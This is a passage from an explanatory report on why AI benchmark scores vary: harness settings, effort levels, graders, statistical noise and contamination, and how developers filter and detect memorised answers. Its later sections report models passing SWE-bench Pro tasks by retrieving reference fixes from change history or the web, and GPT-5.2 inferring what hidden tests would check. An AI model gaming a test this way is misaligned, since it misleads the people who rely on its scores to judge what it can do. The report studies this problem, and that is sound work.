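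Anthropic suggests guaranteeing each container the recommended amount and shutting it down only if it reaches three times that amount. It used this setup for Mythos Preview's score of 82%. It also advises being sceptical of any lead below 3 points unless the two setups are documented and match.

Missing software can have a similar effect. The Chinese developer Z.ai adapted the Terminal-Bench 2.0 containers to Claude Code. The changes included installing a package whose absence had been crashing the harness. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Z.ai reported that these repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

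A tester must also decide whether a crashed run counts as a failure. When Buchanan and colleagues analysed why models failed, they left out the roughly 27% of their trials that ended in crashes, service interruptions or similar errors.

### Token budgets and reasoning effort

A model that thinks longer writes more tokens, so a token limit can cut it off in the middle of a task. Anthropic allowed Mythos Preview a million tokens per task on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with at most 32,000 in any one response. Timeouts are rare on version 4.0, and the benchmark's maintainers report that most of the remaining errors are refusals and responses that exceed the token limit. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and struggled to stay within its limit. A setting that allows responses of 128,000 tokens might have helped it, but the maintainers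 had not turned it on.

Higher effort usually raises a score, but it can lower one. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787 at high effort and $2,992 at max effort. The older Opus 4.7 finished ahead at both settings, with $7,971 at high effort and $10,937 at max.

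Effort also interacts with time limits. Anthropic's default for Mythos 5 is max effort, but the model's 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 comes from a run at high effort. Anthropic does not explain the choice. One likely reason is that a model can run out of time if it thinks for too long.

The effect of effort on a score is often hard to separate from that of the rest of the setup. Toolathlon is a set of 108 tasks that require a model to use office, shopping and data software. Anthropic measured 59.3% for Opus 4.7, while the public leaderboard lists 52.8%. Anthropic estimates that about 3 points of the 6.5-point gap come from its use of a frozen copy of data that changes over time. It adds that the leaderboard used the default configuration rather than max effort, which may explain much of the remainder.

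### Screens and steps in OSWorld

OSWorld-Verified needs its own settings because the model works from screenshots. Anthropic uses a 1080p screen (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) and allows up to 100 action steps per task. A low step limit penalises a model that makes a mistake and needs extra steps to undo it. A higher-resolution screenshot makes small buttons and text easier to read but uses more tokens.

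Anthropic's results on another test, ScreenSpot-Pro, suggest how much the legibility of images affects scores. The model must find a particular button or icon in a screenshot of professional software, and the target covers less than 0.1% of the screen on average. Anthropic shrank the images to at most 1,568 pixels on the longer side for Mythos Preview and 2,576 for Mythos 5. Without tools, Mythos Preview scored 79.3% and Mythos 5 scored 87.3%. With Python and an image-cropping tool, Mythos Preview rose to 93.0% and overtook Mythos 5, which scored 90.7%. Mythos Preview could now enlarge parts of the image, which apparently made up for the lower resolution.

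Anthropic's OSWorld harness had a zoom tool for the same purpose, but it had a bug that appeared when the model sent several actions at once. Anthropic fixed the bug and raised the limit on each turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Mythos Preview, which had scored 79.6% in April 2026, scored 85.4% with both changes. Anthropic did not report the effect of each change separately.

Without the correction, Mythos 5 would have appeared to improve on Mythos Preview. It scored 85.0% under the new setup, which is 5.4 points above Mythos Preview's old score but 0.4 points below the corrected one.

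It also casts doubt on a comparison in OpenAI's table for GPT-5.5, where GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld-Verified by 78.7% to 78.0%. Anthropic described the fix only later, with Opus 4.8, so the 78.0% probably comes from the faulty setup. Errors in the benchmark's tasks also affect every developer's score.

### Attempts and graders

On SWE-bench Multimodal, a version of the benchmark that includes images, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview five times, and the model scored between 56.4% and 61.4%. Anthropic published the average, 59.0%. Publishing the best run instead would have raised the reported score by 2.4 points.

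A developer can also summarise the same attempts in different ways. Anthropic gives three measures for its Toolathlon runs, with three attempts at each task:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one attempt | 59.3% | 59.9% |
| Tasks solved at least once in three attempts | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| Tasks solved on all three attempts | 52.8% | 48.1% |

The newer model is slightly ahead on the first two measures but 4.7 points behind on the third. Someone who needs software to work every time might prefer the older model.

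The rule for passing a task can have an even larger effect. In the Legal Agent Benchmark, a model prepares legal documents, and another model checks them against a list of criteria, typically 56 per task. Opus 4.8 met 89.0% of the criteria on average, but it scored only 9.6% on the benchmark's standard measure, which is the share of tasks where a model meets every criterion.

Faults in a grader can raise or lower scores. Buchanan and colleagues found that the most common fault in Terminal-Bench 2.0 was a mismatch between a task's instructions and its tests. In one task, the tests required the model to leave a database file byte-for-byte unchanged, but this requirement was not in the instructions.

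On another task, polyglot-c-py, the average success rate rose from 5% to 80% after the maintainers corrected the tests. Five such repairs account for about 63% of the total change in success rates on the repaired tasks. On the overfull-hbox task, the success rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because the old test had accepted wrong answers.

These repairs raised some scores by as much as 12 points but barely changed the ranking. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no combination of model and harness moved more than three places. A faulty grader can therefore make absolute scores unreliable but leave the models in roughly the same order.

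A language model used as a grader can make mistakes. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4, as a grader, sometimes failed to give its verdict in the required format, which lowered scores on two tests of reading charts and scientific figures. The company switched to a newer grader and retested its older models with it, so that the effect of the change would not be mistaken for an improvement in its new model.

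### Safeguards that switch models

Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, which can hand a task to Claude Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, this happened in 20.9% of Fable 5's 445 trials, and Opus 4.8 completed the rest of the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88%.

Anthropic measured 82.7% for Opus 4.8 working alone, only 5.3 points below Mythos 5. If the affected tasks were typical, replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 in a fifth of the trials should have lowered the score by about 1.1 points, but it fell by 3.7. Perhaps Mythos 5 has a larger advantage on tasks that set off the safeguards, or perhaps Opus 4.8 does worse when it takes over work in progress. The gap between the expected and actual drops is also small enough that chance could explain it.

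The 84.3% figure is more useful to a customer because it includes the interruptions they would meet. Mythos 5's 88% is better evidence of what the underlying model can do. On SWE-bench Pro, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%.

### What a two-point lead is worth

Chance affects a score even when the setup is identical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which is chance variation between individual attempts, from data noise, which is chance in which tasks the benchmark contains. Repeating the test reduces only prediction noise.

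Let *V*₁ be the variance (a measure of spread) that comes from the choice of tasks, and *V*₂ the variance from rerunning the same task. For an average over *N* tasks with *K* attempts at each, the standard error is:

standard error = √((*V*₁ + *V*₂/*K*) / *N*)

When each attempt either passes or fails, *V*₁ and *V*₂ add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score as a fraction. For Mythos Preview's 82% on 89 tasks, the standard error for a single run is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 89), or about 4.1 points. Five attempts reduce this somewhat, depending on how much of the variance comes from reruns.

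Someone who cares only about these 89 tasks can ignore *V*₁. With five runs of each task, the remaining noise is at most √(0.82 × 0.18 / 445), or about 1.8 points. It would be that high only if every task were equally hard for the model. In practice, a model solves some tasks every time and others never, so the true figure is lower.

The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists margins of error of 1.1 to 1.7 points. These are too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. They indicate how much a score might change if someone repeated the test, but not how well the result would carry over to other command-line work. Wang makes the same criticism of the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench 2.0.

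Suppose one model scores 84% and another 82%, a difference of fewer than two tasks out of 89. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5.7 points, so a lead would have to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant by the usual test. Even if we only ask which model is better at these particular tasks, the rerun noise in the difference could be as high as 2.5 points. A two-point lead is therefore weak evidence that the first model is better, even with the same memory, time limits and harness. Error margins also don't account for memorised answers, which could raise a score on every run.

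Comparing the models task by task gives a more precise answer. Tasks that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, so much of the data noise cancels out when we subtract one result from the other. Wang found that with one attempt per task, the standard error of the difference is typically about the same as that of a single score. Here that would be about 4 points instead of 5.7.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points before an ordinary comparison can tell them apart. Comparing their results problem by problem reduces that to 8 points, and also averaging several attempts at each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

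A two-point lead can be strong or weak evidence that one model is better, depending on how many tasks it comes from. Suppose two models each make five attempts at the 89 tasks. In one case, the first model always solves two tasks that the second never solves, and they score the same on the rest. If the models were equal, there would be a one-in-four chance that both of those tasks favoured the first. In another case, the first model succeeds one extra time out of five on each of nine tasks, and they again score the same on the rest. If the models were equal, the chance that all nine tasks favoured the first would be only about one in 500. Real results are less tidy, but the same principle applies.

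A reader can do this for many entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard because the teams' logs are public. The survey of harnesses drew on 32,604 individual trials from those logs. A reader cannot do the same with a release table, which gives only the totals.

Harder tasks can also help to separate strong models, which have little room to differ when they solve nearly everything. Terminal-Bench's maintainers ran Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on two versions of the benchmark. On version 2.1, the models scored 83.8% and 78.9%, a gap of 4.9 points. On the 74 harder tasks of version 3.0, they scored 33.8% and 21.1%, a gap of 12.7 points. If we again treat the scores as independent, the gap grows from about 0.8 standard errors to 1.8.

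## How benchmark answers reach a model

A model can learn a benchmark's answers from its training data or look them up on the web during the test. These two routes need separate remedies, with filtering of the training data for the first and no web access during the test for the second.

### Routes into the training data

Developers gather much of their training data with crawlers, programs that copy public web pages in bulk. Anthropic says its crawler skips pages that require a password or sign-in and obeys "robots.txt" files, in which website owners list what crawlers may copy. The crawler can copy most other public pages. Claude Fable 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so its training data may include almost two years of web pages about SWE-bench Verified, which appeared in August 2024.

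For SWE-bench, the most direct source of answers is the project's code. A gold patch appears in the project's GitHub history and usually remains in later versions of the program, and the release notes may also describe it.

OpenAI first saw signs of contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, require a new parameter (a named option that a programmer can set) called `edit_only`, although the task description never explicitly asks for it. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that `edit_only` was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did introduce it in 4.1. The model identified the code it was given as a development version of Django 4.1, probably from before `edit_only` was added, and decided to add the parameter because hidden tests would check for it.

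GPT-5.2 could have done this from Django's release notes alone, without ever seeing SWE-bench or the gold patch. A programmer who follows Django closely might have known the same thing. It is hard to prevent answers from reaching a model this way, because removing the release notes from the training data would leave the model knowing less about Django.

Answers can also come from online copies of a benchmark, which a crawler can collect as easily as any other page. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article from the programming-tool company Cursor, Jain mentions a web page that reproduced SWE-bench material, including the hidden tests and a gold patch.

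Answers also spread through discussion of a benchmark. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. The blog post *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the benchmark's answers leak through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. To estimate how many had reached Claude Mythos Preview in training, Anthropic gave the model the questions without web access or time to think. It answered 24.0% correctly. Some of the longer responses contained deduction, so Anthropic also checked the responses of up to 5,000 tokens separately, and 15.1% of those were correct. Anthropic considers 15.1% the better upper limit on memorisation. The true figure could be lower, since a model may know an obscure fact without having seen the benchmark.

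A benchmark's images can also reach a model through other publications that contain them. MMMU-Pro takes its questions from material such as university exams, textbooks and quiz sites. Anthropic found a large fraction of the benchmark's images in its training data, mostly from textbooks, homework-help sites and document collections that had reprinted the originals. Many of those pages probably don't mention MMMU-Pro, so searching for the benchmark's name would not find them. Anthropic could not determine how much this affected the model's score and left MMMU-Pro out of the system card.

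A model can also learn answers from text that earlier models generated. Developers train partly on such text, called synthetic data, and people post models' answers online. When Anthropic searched the training data of Claude Opus 4.5, it found model-generated answers to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

### How developers filter the training data

Decontamination means removing benchmark material from a model's training data before training. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the company's text filters in unusual detail.

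One filter removes any document that contains exact copies of at least five question-and-answer pairs. This works well for multiple-choice tests, which people often repost as long lists. But a forum thread that discusses fewer than five questions stays in the training data.

For longer tasks, Anthropic uses approximate matching. A program splits the benchmark and every training document into overlapping sequences of 20 consecutive tokens, called "20-grams" (tokens 1 to 20, tokens 2 to 21, and so on). Anthropic drops a document if more than 40% of its 20-grams also appear in any benchmark.

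This rule can still detect a copy after a few small edits, but not after a thorough rewording. A 400-token problem contains 381 20-token sequences, and changing a single token in the middle breaks 20 of them. Twelve well-spaced changes break 240 and leave 37% intact, which puts the copy below the cutoff even though 97% of its tokens are unchanged. A paraphrase changes far more than that. A translation would share almost no sequences with the original, apart from formulas or computer code.

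An overlap filter can miss even a word-for-word repost if it measures overlap as a share of the whole document. A 400-token problem on a 10,000-token web page accounts for only about 4% of the page's sequences. Likewise, a five-line gold patch is a tiny part of a code file with hundreds of lines.

For images, Anthropic compares perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints of a picture's appearance. One simple method shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average, which gives a string of 64 ones and zeros. Resizing or compressing the picture barely changes the string, but cropping it, redrawing it or photographing the whole textbook page can change the string a lot. Translating the labels can too, if they fill much of the picture.

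Filtering out a benchmark's images does not remove its text. Anthropic thoroughly filtered out the images from CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, but still found most of the benchmark's questions and answers in the training data as text.

Some benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, have a canary string in their files. This is a unique, meaningless sequence of characters that developers can search for so that they can discard whatever contains it. Anthropic removes documents with known canaries and sometimes whole collections of associated documents. The method can catch a file that no text comparison would, but only if the canary is still there. People who paraphrase a task, translate it or paste it into a forum usually leave out the canary. Canaries also cannot filter out the original source of a SWE-bench task, because the bug report and the fix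 were public before the benchmark was made.

After filtering Opus 4.5's training data, Anthropic searched what remained by hand. It confirmed low contamination for many benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, but not for the AIME. One AIME problem asks for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple, with the answer given as the sum of the numerator and denominator in lowest terms.

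Opus 4.5 correctly counted 27,904 suitable sets out of 32,768, then subtracted one for the empty set, which its count had already excluded. The numbers in its last line, 27,903 and 32,768, add up to 60,671, but the model wrote 237. That is the right answer, because 27,904/32,768 reduces to 109/128, and 109 plus 128 is 237. Nothing in the model's working leads to 237, and Anthropic regards this as a sign of memorisation. Its investigation found that the filters had missed rephrased questions and official solutions, as well as the model-generated answers.

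Benchmark makers can also make their material harder to collect. OpenAI recommends putting benchmark files behind a password. Scale AI chose projects with strong "copyleft" licences for the public part of SWE-bench Pro, according to its description on Harbor, a site that distributes benchmarks. These licences require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to share it on the same terms. That may discourage companies from training on the code, but it does not stop a crawler from copying it.

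The licences may have helped for a while. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that contamination on SWE-bench Pro was much rarer than on SWE-bench Verified, and that no model it tested had reproduced a complete gold patch. Two months later, in its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described SWE-bench Pro as having "no public ground-truth leakage" but also reported signs of memorisation on it.

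### Answers found during the test

Some benchmarks allow the model to search the web. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 64.7% with web search and other tools. Search is a legitimate way to answer a hard question, but a model might find a page that contains the exam's answers.

Anthropic blocks a list of websites known to discuss the exam, so that the model can neither find them in search results nor open them. Because the list covers only sites that Anthropic knows about, another Claude model then reads every transcript for signs that an answer came from such a source, and Anthropic marks confirmed cases as wrong. Anthropic was still publishing a blocklist with its system card in September 2026.

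The effect of leaked answers can be small. In February 2026, Anthropic lowered two BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.24 points each after discovering that the model had come across answers online. When Anthropic blocked the leaks, the model still solved 8 of the 11 affected problems.

The effect can be much larger on programming benchmarks. In May 2026, the startup Datacurve reported that some models had passed SWE-bench Pro tasks by copying the reference fix from the project's change history, which was still in the test environment. VentureBeat reported that this accounted for about 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Claude Opus 4.6's in the runs Datacurve reviewed. Gemini models copied the fix in around 1% of runs, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

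Datacurve's sample was small. It had about 90 runs per model, and each of the Claude percentages comes from roughly a dozen runs. A language model classified the runs. The AI Engineer conference's summary of a Datacurve talk describes the 18% and 25% as attempts to retrieve the fix, not confirmed retrievals. Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the result because it was launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. It did publish its tasks and logs for others to check. VentureBeat's article includes no reply from Anthropic or Scale AI, and its author suggests the behaviour could count as resourcefulness.

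Cursor's larger study supports the general finding. Jain had an AI auditor examine 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort. The auditor concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the public web and less often from the change history. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor promotes its own private benchmark, but it had little to gain from showing that its model's score dropped the most in the study.

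Opus 4.6 lost less than a point in Cursor's test, which is hard to reconcile with Datacurve's 25%. Perhaps the model would have solved most of those tasks anyway, or Datacurve's small sample was unrepresentative. The instructions also differed, and Jain found that models looked for existing fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping.

Blocking access to the answers can change a ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Composer 2.5 narrowly beat GPT-5.4 under the normal setup, 79.15% to 79.00%, but trailed it in the restricted environment, 71.6% to 75.2%. Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 shrank from 13.4 points to 7.6. Some of the lost points may be due to losing legitimate help, such as online documentation, but Opus 4.6's tiny drop suggests that this matters little.

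Several testers now block these routes. Epoch AI describes a *SWE-bench Verified* setup with no network access and no change history from after the original bug report. CAIS hides the history and cuts off access to GitHub in its version of SWE-bench Pro, but warns that the official copies may still be vulnerable. Terminal-Bench requires the full log of every passing trial on its 2.0 leaderboard and scores a trial as zero if the model found the solution online.

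### How much memorised answers can raise a score

Suppose a model would solve a share *p* of a benchmark's tasks by its own skill, and it has memorised the answers to a share *m*. If it passes every memorised task and those tasks are of typical difficulty, then:

score = *m* + (1 − *m*)*p* = *p* + *m*(1 − *p*)

Memorised answers help only on tasks that the model would otherwise have failed. If a model has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the tasks and would otherwise have scored *p*, its score rises by *m*(1 − *p*). With *m* = 10%, a model that would have scored 50% gains 5 points, while one that would have scored 90% gains only 1 point. In both cases, the model fails 10% fewer tasks.

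The example's figure of 10% is plausible. When Anthropic screened Mythos Preview, it flagged 8–15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks, using a setting chosen to flag too many tasks rather than too few.

The gain is smaller if the model remembers only part of an answer and still fails some of the memorised tasks. It can be larger if those tasks are unusually hard. GPT-5.2's 31 near-impossible tasks make up 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified. For a model with a true score of 80%, the formula predicts a gain of about 1.2 points from memorising that share. But if GPT-5.2 would have failed all 31 without help from its training data, the gain was 6.2 points.

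The same arithmetic applies to answers found during a test. In Cursor's study, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14.1 points when retrieval was restricted. If the restrictions affected only those tasks, the model still solved about three-quarters of them by itself.

Memorisation can also make a lead look smaller than it is. If two models would score 50% and 90% without memorisation, and both have memorised the same tenth of the tasks, their scores rise to 55% and 91%, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 36. A model gains an unfair lead only if it has memorised more tasks than its rival, or tasks that its rival cannot solve.

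## How developers look for memorised answers

To correct a score for memorisation, a developer would have to know what share of the tasks the model has memorised. Nobody can measure that directly, so developers use indirect methods. They ask the model what it remembers, compare its answers with the official ones, or change the test so that a memorised answer no longer helps.

### Questioning the model

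A model that can recite a bug fix without seeing the code has probably memorised it. In February 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for this on every task in SWE-bench Verified, using GPT-5 to question them.

For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the identification number, the bug report, the gold patch and the tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to get details of the task from the other model. It could reword its questions, change the model's background instructions, or write the first words of the model's reply (prefilling). In two of the published examples, the prefilled text began with "Let me be precise", which makes a refusal or a vague summary less likely. After each turn, a judge model graded how much new detail about the task had appeared, from "none" to "strong", and GPT-5 could then change its approach.

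GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used a second judge model to check every "strong" case for this. People also reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced parts of a bug report or a gold patch for some tasks, but some of the published examples are more convincing than others. In the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a Django fix when given only the task number. The fix changes the end of a search pattern from `$` to `\Z` in two places, so that a username can no longer end with a line break.

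GPT-5.2-Chat received a task number and most of the title of a Django bug report about a login function that queried the database even when there was no username. The model produced the two lines of code that the gold patch adds, including a check for a missing password, which was not in the prompt. OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch, but the model put the lines before the code that looks for a username stored under another name, such as an email address. The gold patch puts them after that code. Placed before it, they could reject valid logins. The model had memorised the wording of the fix but not its position, so a patch copied from that memory might have failed the tests.

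Claude Opus 4.5's example comes from Astropy, a library for astronomers. The gold patch only deletes code. The model named the right file and function, and quoted the deleted lines and the comment above them word for word. But the model could have learned those lines from any copy of Astropy made before the fix, and in a real test it would see them anyway. The example shows that Opus 4.5 knew Astropy's code extremely well, but it is weaker evidence of memorising the answer than reciting new code found only in the fix would be.

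OpenAI does not report how many tasks produced a "strong" result for each model, so readers cannot tell how much of the benchmark any of them had memorised. The study also left out reasoning models, which developers usually use for their best scores. A model that shows no sign of memorisation when questioned may still reproduce a memorised fix when given the surrounding code.

OpenAI used the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro and found that leaks were rarer and that no model recited a complete gold patch. The lower number of partial leaks suggests that models had memorised less of the benchmark. The lack of complete patches is weaker evidence of this, because SWE-bench Pro's reference solutions are long, and reciting one in full is much harder than reciting two lines of Django.

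### Comparing patches with the reference solution

Anthropic instead examines what a model writes during the test. For its April 2026 system card, it screened the patches that Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and a Claude Sonnet model produced for 1,528 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro.

An auditor, which is also a Claude model, compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the tested model memorised the solution. Matching code counts as evidence if there were other reasonable ways to write it, and so does a comment with the same distinctive wording. Anthropic tells the auditor to discount any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. In the `kernS` example, the obvious fix is to give the variable a value before using it, so two programmers working independently might write nearly the same patch.

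A simpler rule, used alongside the auditor, flags any patch that repeats a substantial part of the gold patch's comments word for word. Comments are useful evidence because they are notes for human readers and don't affect how the program runs, so a model can pass the tests without matching any of them.

Anthropic describes a case in which Mythos Preview worked out a solution, built it and tested it. The model seemed to recall the gold patch only at the end, and its final version contained the same helper functions as that patch. The overlap is good evidence of memorisation, but the model may not have needed the memory to pass.

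If either method flags even one attempt at a task by any of the models, Anthropic marks the task as possibly memorised and excludes it when recalculating every model's score. Anthropic considers this a cautious way to judge Mythos Preview, because it also excludes tasks that only the older models may have memorised.

The rule also lets false alarms accumulate. Suppose the auditor wrongly flags 1% of patches, and three models make five attempts at each task. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag on a task is:

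1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%

That is near the top of the 8–15% range Anthropic reports for its main cutoff, a probability of 0.7. Real errors would probably cluster on tasks with one natural solution, so they would affect fewer tasks than this. Anthropic calls its detectors imperfect but gives no error rate, so we can't tell how many flags are false.

The auditor can also miss memorised answers. It checks only the finished patch, so it cannot detect that a model had memorised which file to open, or that it rewrote a memorised solution in its own style. It would probably also have missed that GPT-5.2 had memorised Django's `edit_only` parameter, because the tests require that exact name and every successful patch therefore contains it. The auditor can also miss very short memorised fixes, because it discounts the kind of overlap they would produce.

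Anthropic recalculated the scores at every possible cutoff, and Mythos Preview stayed well ahead of the older models throughout.

### Searching the training data and rewriting the questions

A developer can search its own training data for a benchmark's answers. Anthropic did this for CharXiv Reasoning, the benchmark about scientific charts, and found most of its question-and-answer pairs. It searched all of Mythos Preview's pretraining data for exact matches, using only questions whose answers have distinctive wording. An answer such as "3" would match many unrelated documents. It searched for the images separately. The text matches proved that the data was contaminated, but not whether the model had memorised the answers.

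To check for memorised answers, Anthropic's staff rewrote a sample of the questions by hand. They changed the question or the chart so that the correct answer was different but the difficulty was about the same. For example, a question might ask for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. A model that repeats the original answer will get the new question wrong.

This makes rewriting the questions a sensitive test. As before, let *p* be the share of questions the model could answer by its own skill and *m* the share it has memorised. Its score on the original questions is *p* + *m*(1 − *p*). If it gives the old answer to every question it has memorised, its score on the new version is (1 − *m*)*p*, which is lower by exactly *m*. A model with a true score of 85% that has memorised a tenth of the answers gains only 1.5 points on the original, but it would lose 10 points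 when the questions change. If it instead works out the new answers, it loses only the 1.5 points it had gained.

Anthropic gave 100 rewritten questions to Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro. All three scored higher on them than on the originals, and Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to Mythos Preview's score.

The evidence is good enough to rule out a large effect. Without tools, Mythos Preview scored 86.1% on CharXiv and Opus 4.6 scored 61.5%. If memorised answers explained most of that gap, Mythos Preview should have done much worse on the new questions. A small effect could have gone unnoticed, because with 100 questions the standard error of a score around 86% is about 3.5 points. All three models scored higher on the new questions, which suggests that those questions were slightly easier, and this could also have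 hidden a small loss. Rewriting the questions cannot detect every benefit of contamination, because a model that had read the paper a chart came from might remember the data and do better on both versions.

Anthropic could not use the same method on MMMU-Pro. Only a few of its questions involve charts and figures that are easy to alter without changing the difficulty, and Anthropic thought that testing those alone would give a biased picture. It had no fair way to estimate the effect of contamination, so it left the score out. This left readers without a comparison with other companies' models, but a score with an unknown error would have been hard to use.

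### Taking away the tools

A model that can answer BrowseComp's questions without searching the web may have seen the answers before. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview without web access and estimated from the results that it had memorised at most 15.1% of the answers. The model scored 86.9% with web search and other tools.

The formula for memorised answers gives a rough idea of how much they could have raised that score. If Mythos Preview had memorised 15.1% of the answers, and those questions were of typical difficulty, its score without memorisation would be:

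(0.869 − 0.151) / (1 − 0.151) ≈ 84.6%

Memorisation would then have added about 2.3 points. That is small compared with the whole score but large compared with Mythos Preview's 3.2-point lead over Opus 4.6, which scored 83.7%. Opus 4.6 may have memorised answers too, in which case correcting both scores would reduce the lead by less than 2.3 points. The April system card gives no equivalent figure for Opus 4.6, so the lead is hard to interpret.

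The true share of memorised answers could be higher than 15.1%. A model with only a vague memory of an answer might fail when it has to reply immediately, but succeed when it can think or run one search to check its guess. Mythos Preview used about 226,000 tokens per question to get its best score, while Opus 4.6 used 1.11 million. Anthropic presents the lower token use as a gain in efficiency, and it probably is one, but half-remembered answers would also reduce the tokens needed for a search.

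Someone has to read the record of a model's searches to detect answers it found during the test, because taking away its tools cannot reveal them. Of the 11 BrowseComp problems affected in Opus 4.6's case, nine were ordinary leaks, in which the model happened to come across the answer while searching the web, according to Context Studios' *Claude Opus 4.6 Eval Integrity Crisis*.

### Questions newer than the model

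The simplest way to rule out memorised answers is to use questions written after the model's training cutoff. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for high-school students, took place on March 21 and 22, after the cutoff for Mythos Preview. It has six problems, each requiring a full proof. Anthropic ran the model ten times on each problem without tools, and it scored 97.6%. Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%.

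Proofs are harder to grade than numerical answers, so Anthropic followed the procedure of MathArena, a project that tests models on recent mathematics contests. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each proof, then three models graded it, and the lowest grade counted. Two of the graders were Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic acknowledges that this could favour its model, but notes that the third grader, Gemini, found nothing wrong with 58 of the 60 proofs. Anthropic's grading seems to have been slightly stricter than MathArena's, which gave Opus 4.6 a score of 47.0%.

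Anthropic later tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same contest, where it scored 96.7%, compared with 69.3% for its predecessor. The blog post *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) says the exam's date rules out contamination. That is right for these six problems if the cutoff applies to every stage of training. A new problem may still resemble an old one, but recognising a familiar technique is part of what a mathematics contest tests.

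These results are good evidence that the models had become much better at writing proofs, but they provide little evidence about whether the same models had memorised programming tasks. There were also only six problems, so each was worth almost 17 percentage points.

A new contest is useful for this kind of test only for a short time. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1, so the model's training data may include published solutions to USAMO 2026, which was held in March. The model's system card has no section on that contest. A developer that relies on an annual contest may have to wait many months for the next one.

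### Tests by outsiders

Outside researchers cannot search a company's training data. Some statistical tests measure how predictable a piece of text is to a model, since memorised text is unusually predictable, but these tests require internal data that outsiders cannot get for most commercial models. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing a model's performance on famous tasks with its performance on similar, less famous ones.

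In their main test, a model received a project's name and the text of a bug report, but none of the code. It had to name a file that needed changing, and its answer counted as correct if the gold patch changed that file. The projects behind SWE-bench Verified contain about 760 Python files on average, so a random guess would almost never succeed. OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten models tested, was right 76% of the time.

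A high score is not enough to prove memorisation. A programmer who knows Django well could often guess the file from the description of a bug. The team therefore repeated the test on five other sets of tasks. The last column averages the ten models' scores in the paper's chart:

| Set of tasks | Tasks | o3 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 67% |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 200 | 69% | 64% |
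| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 59% | 50% |
| Issues from seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 55% | 50% |
| RefactorBench (reorganising Python code) | 39 | 43% | 34% |
| SWE-bench C# (a Microsoft internal benchmark) | 75 | 30% | 25% |

The paper's abstract gives 53% as the highest score on projects outside SWE-bench, but its chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus.

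The most informative comparison is between SWE-bench Verified and the newer issues from the same projects. General knowledge of how Django arranges its files should help with both, yet the average falls from 67% to 50%. For o3, the gap is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The models probably remembered something about the older issues themselves.

Other explanations are possible. Newer issues may involve files that the projects added or moved after a model's training, and the easier bugs may already have been fixed. Liang and colleagues compared the number of files and the length of descriptions for three of the six sets, but not for this one.

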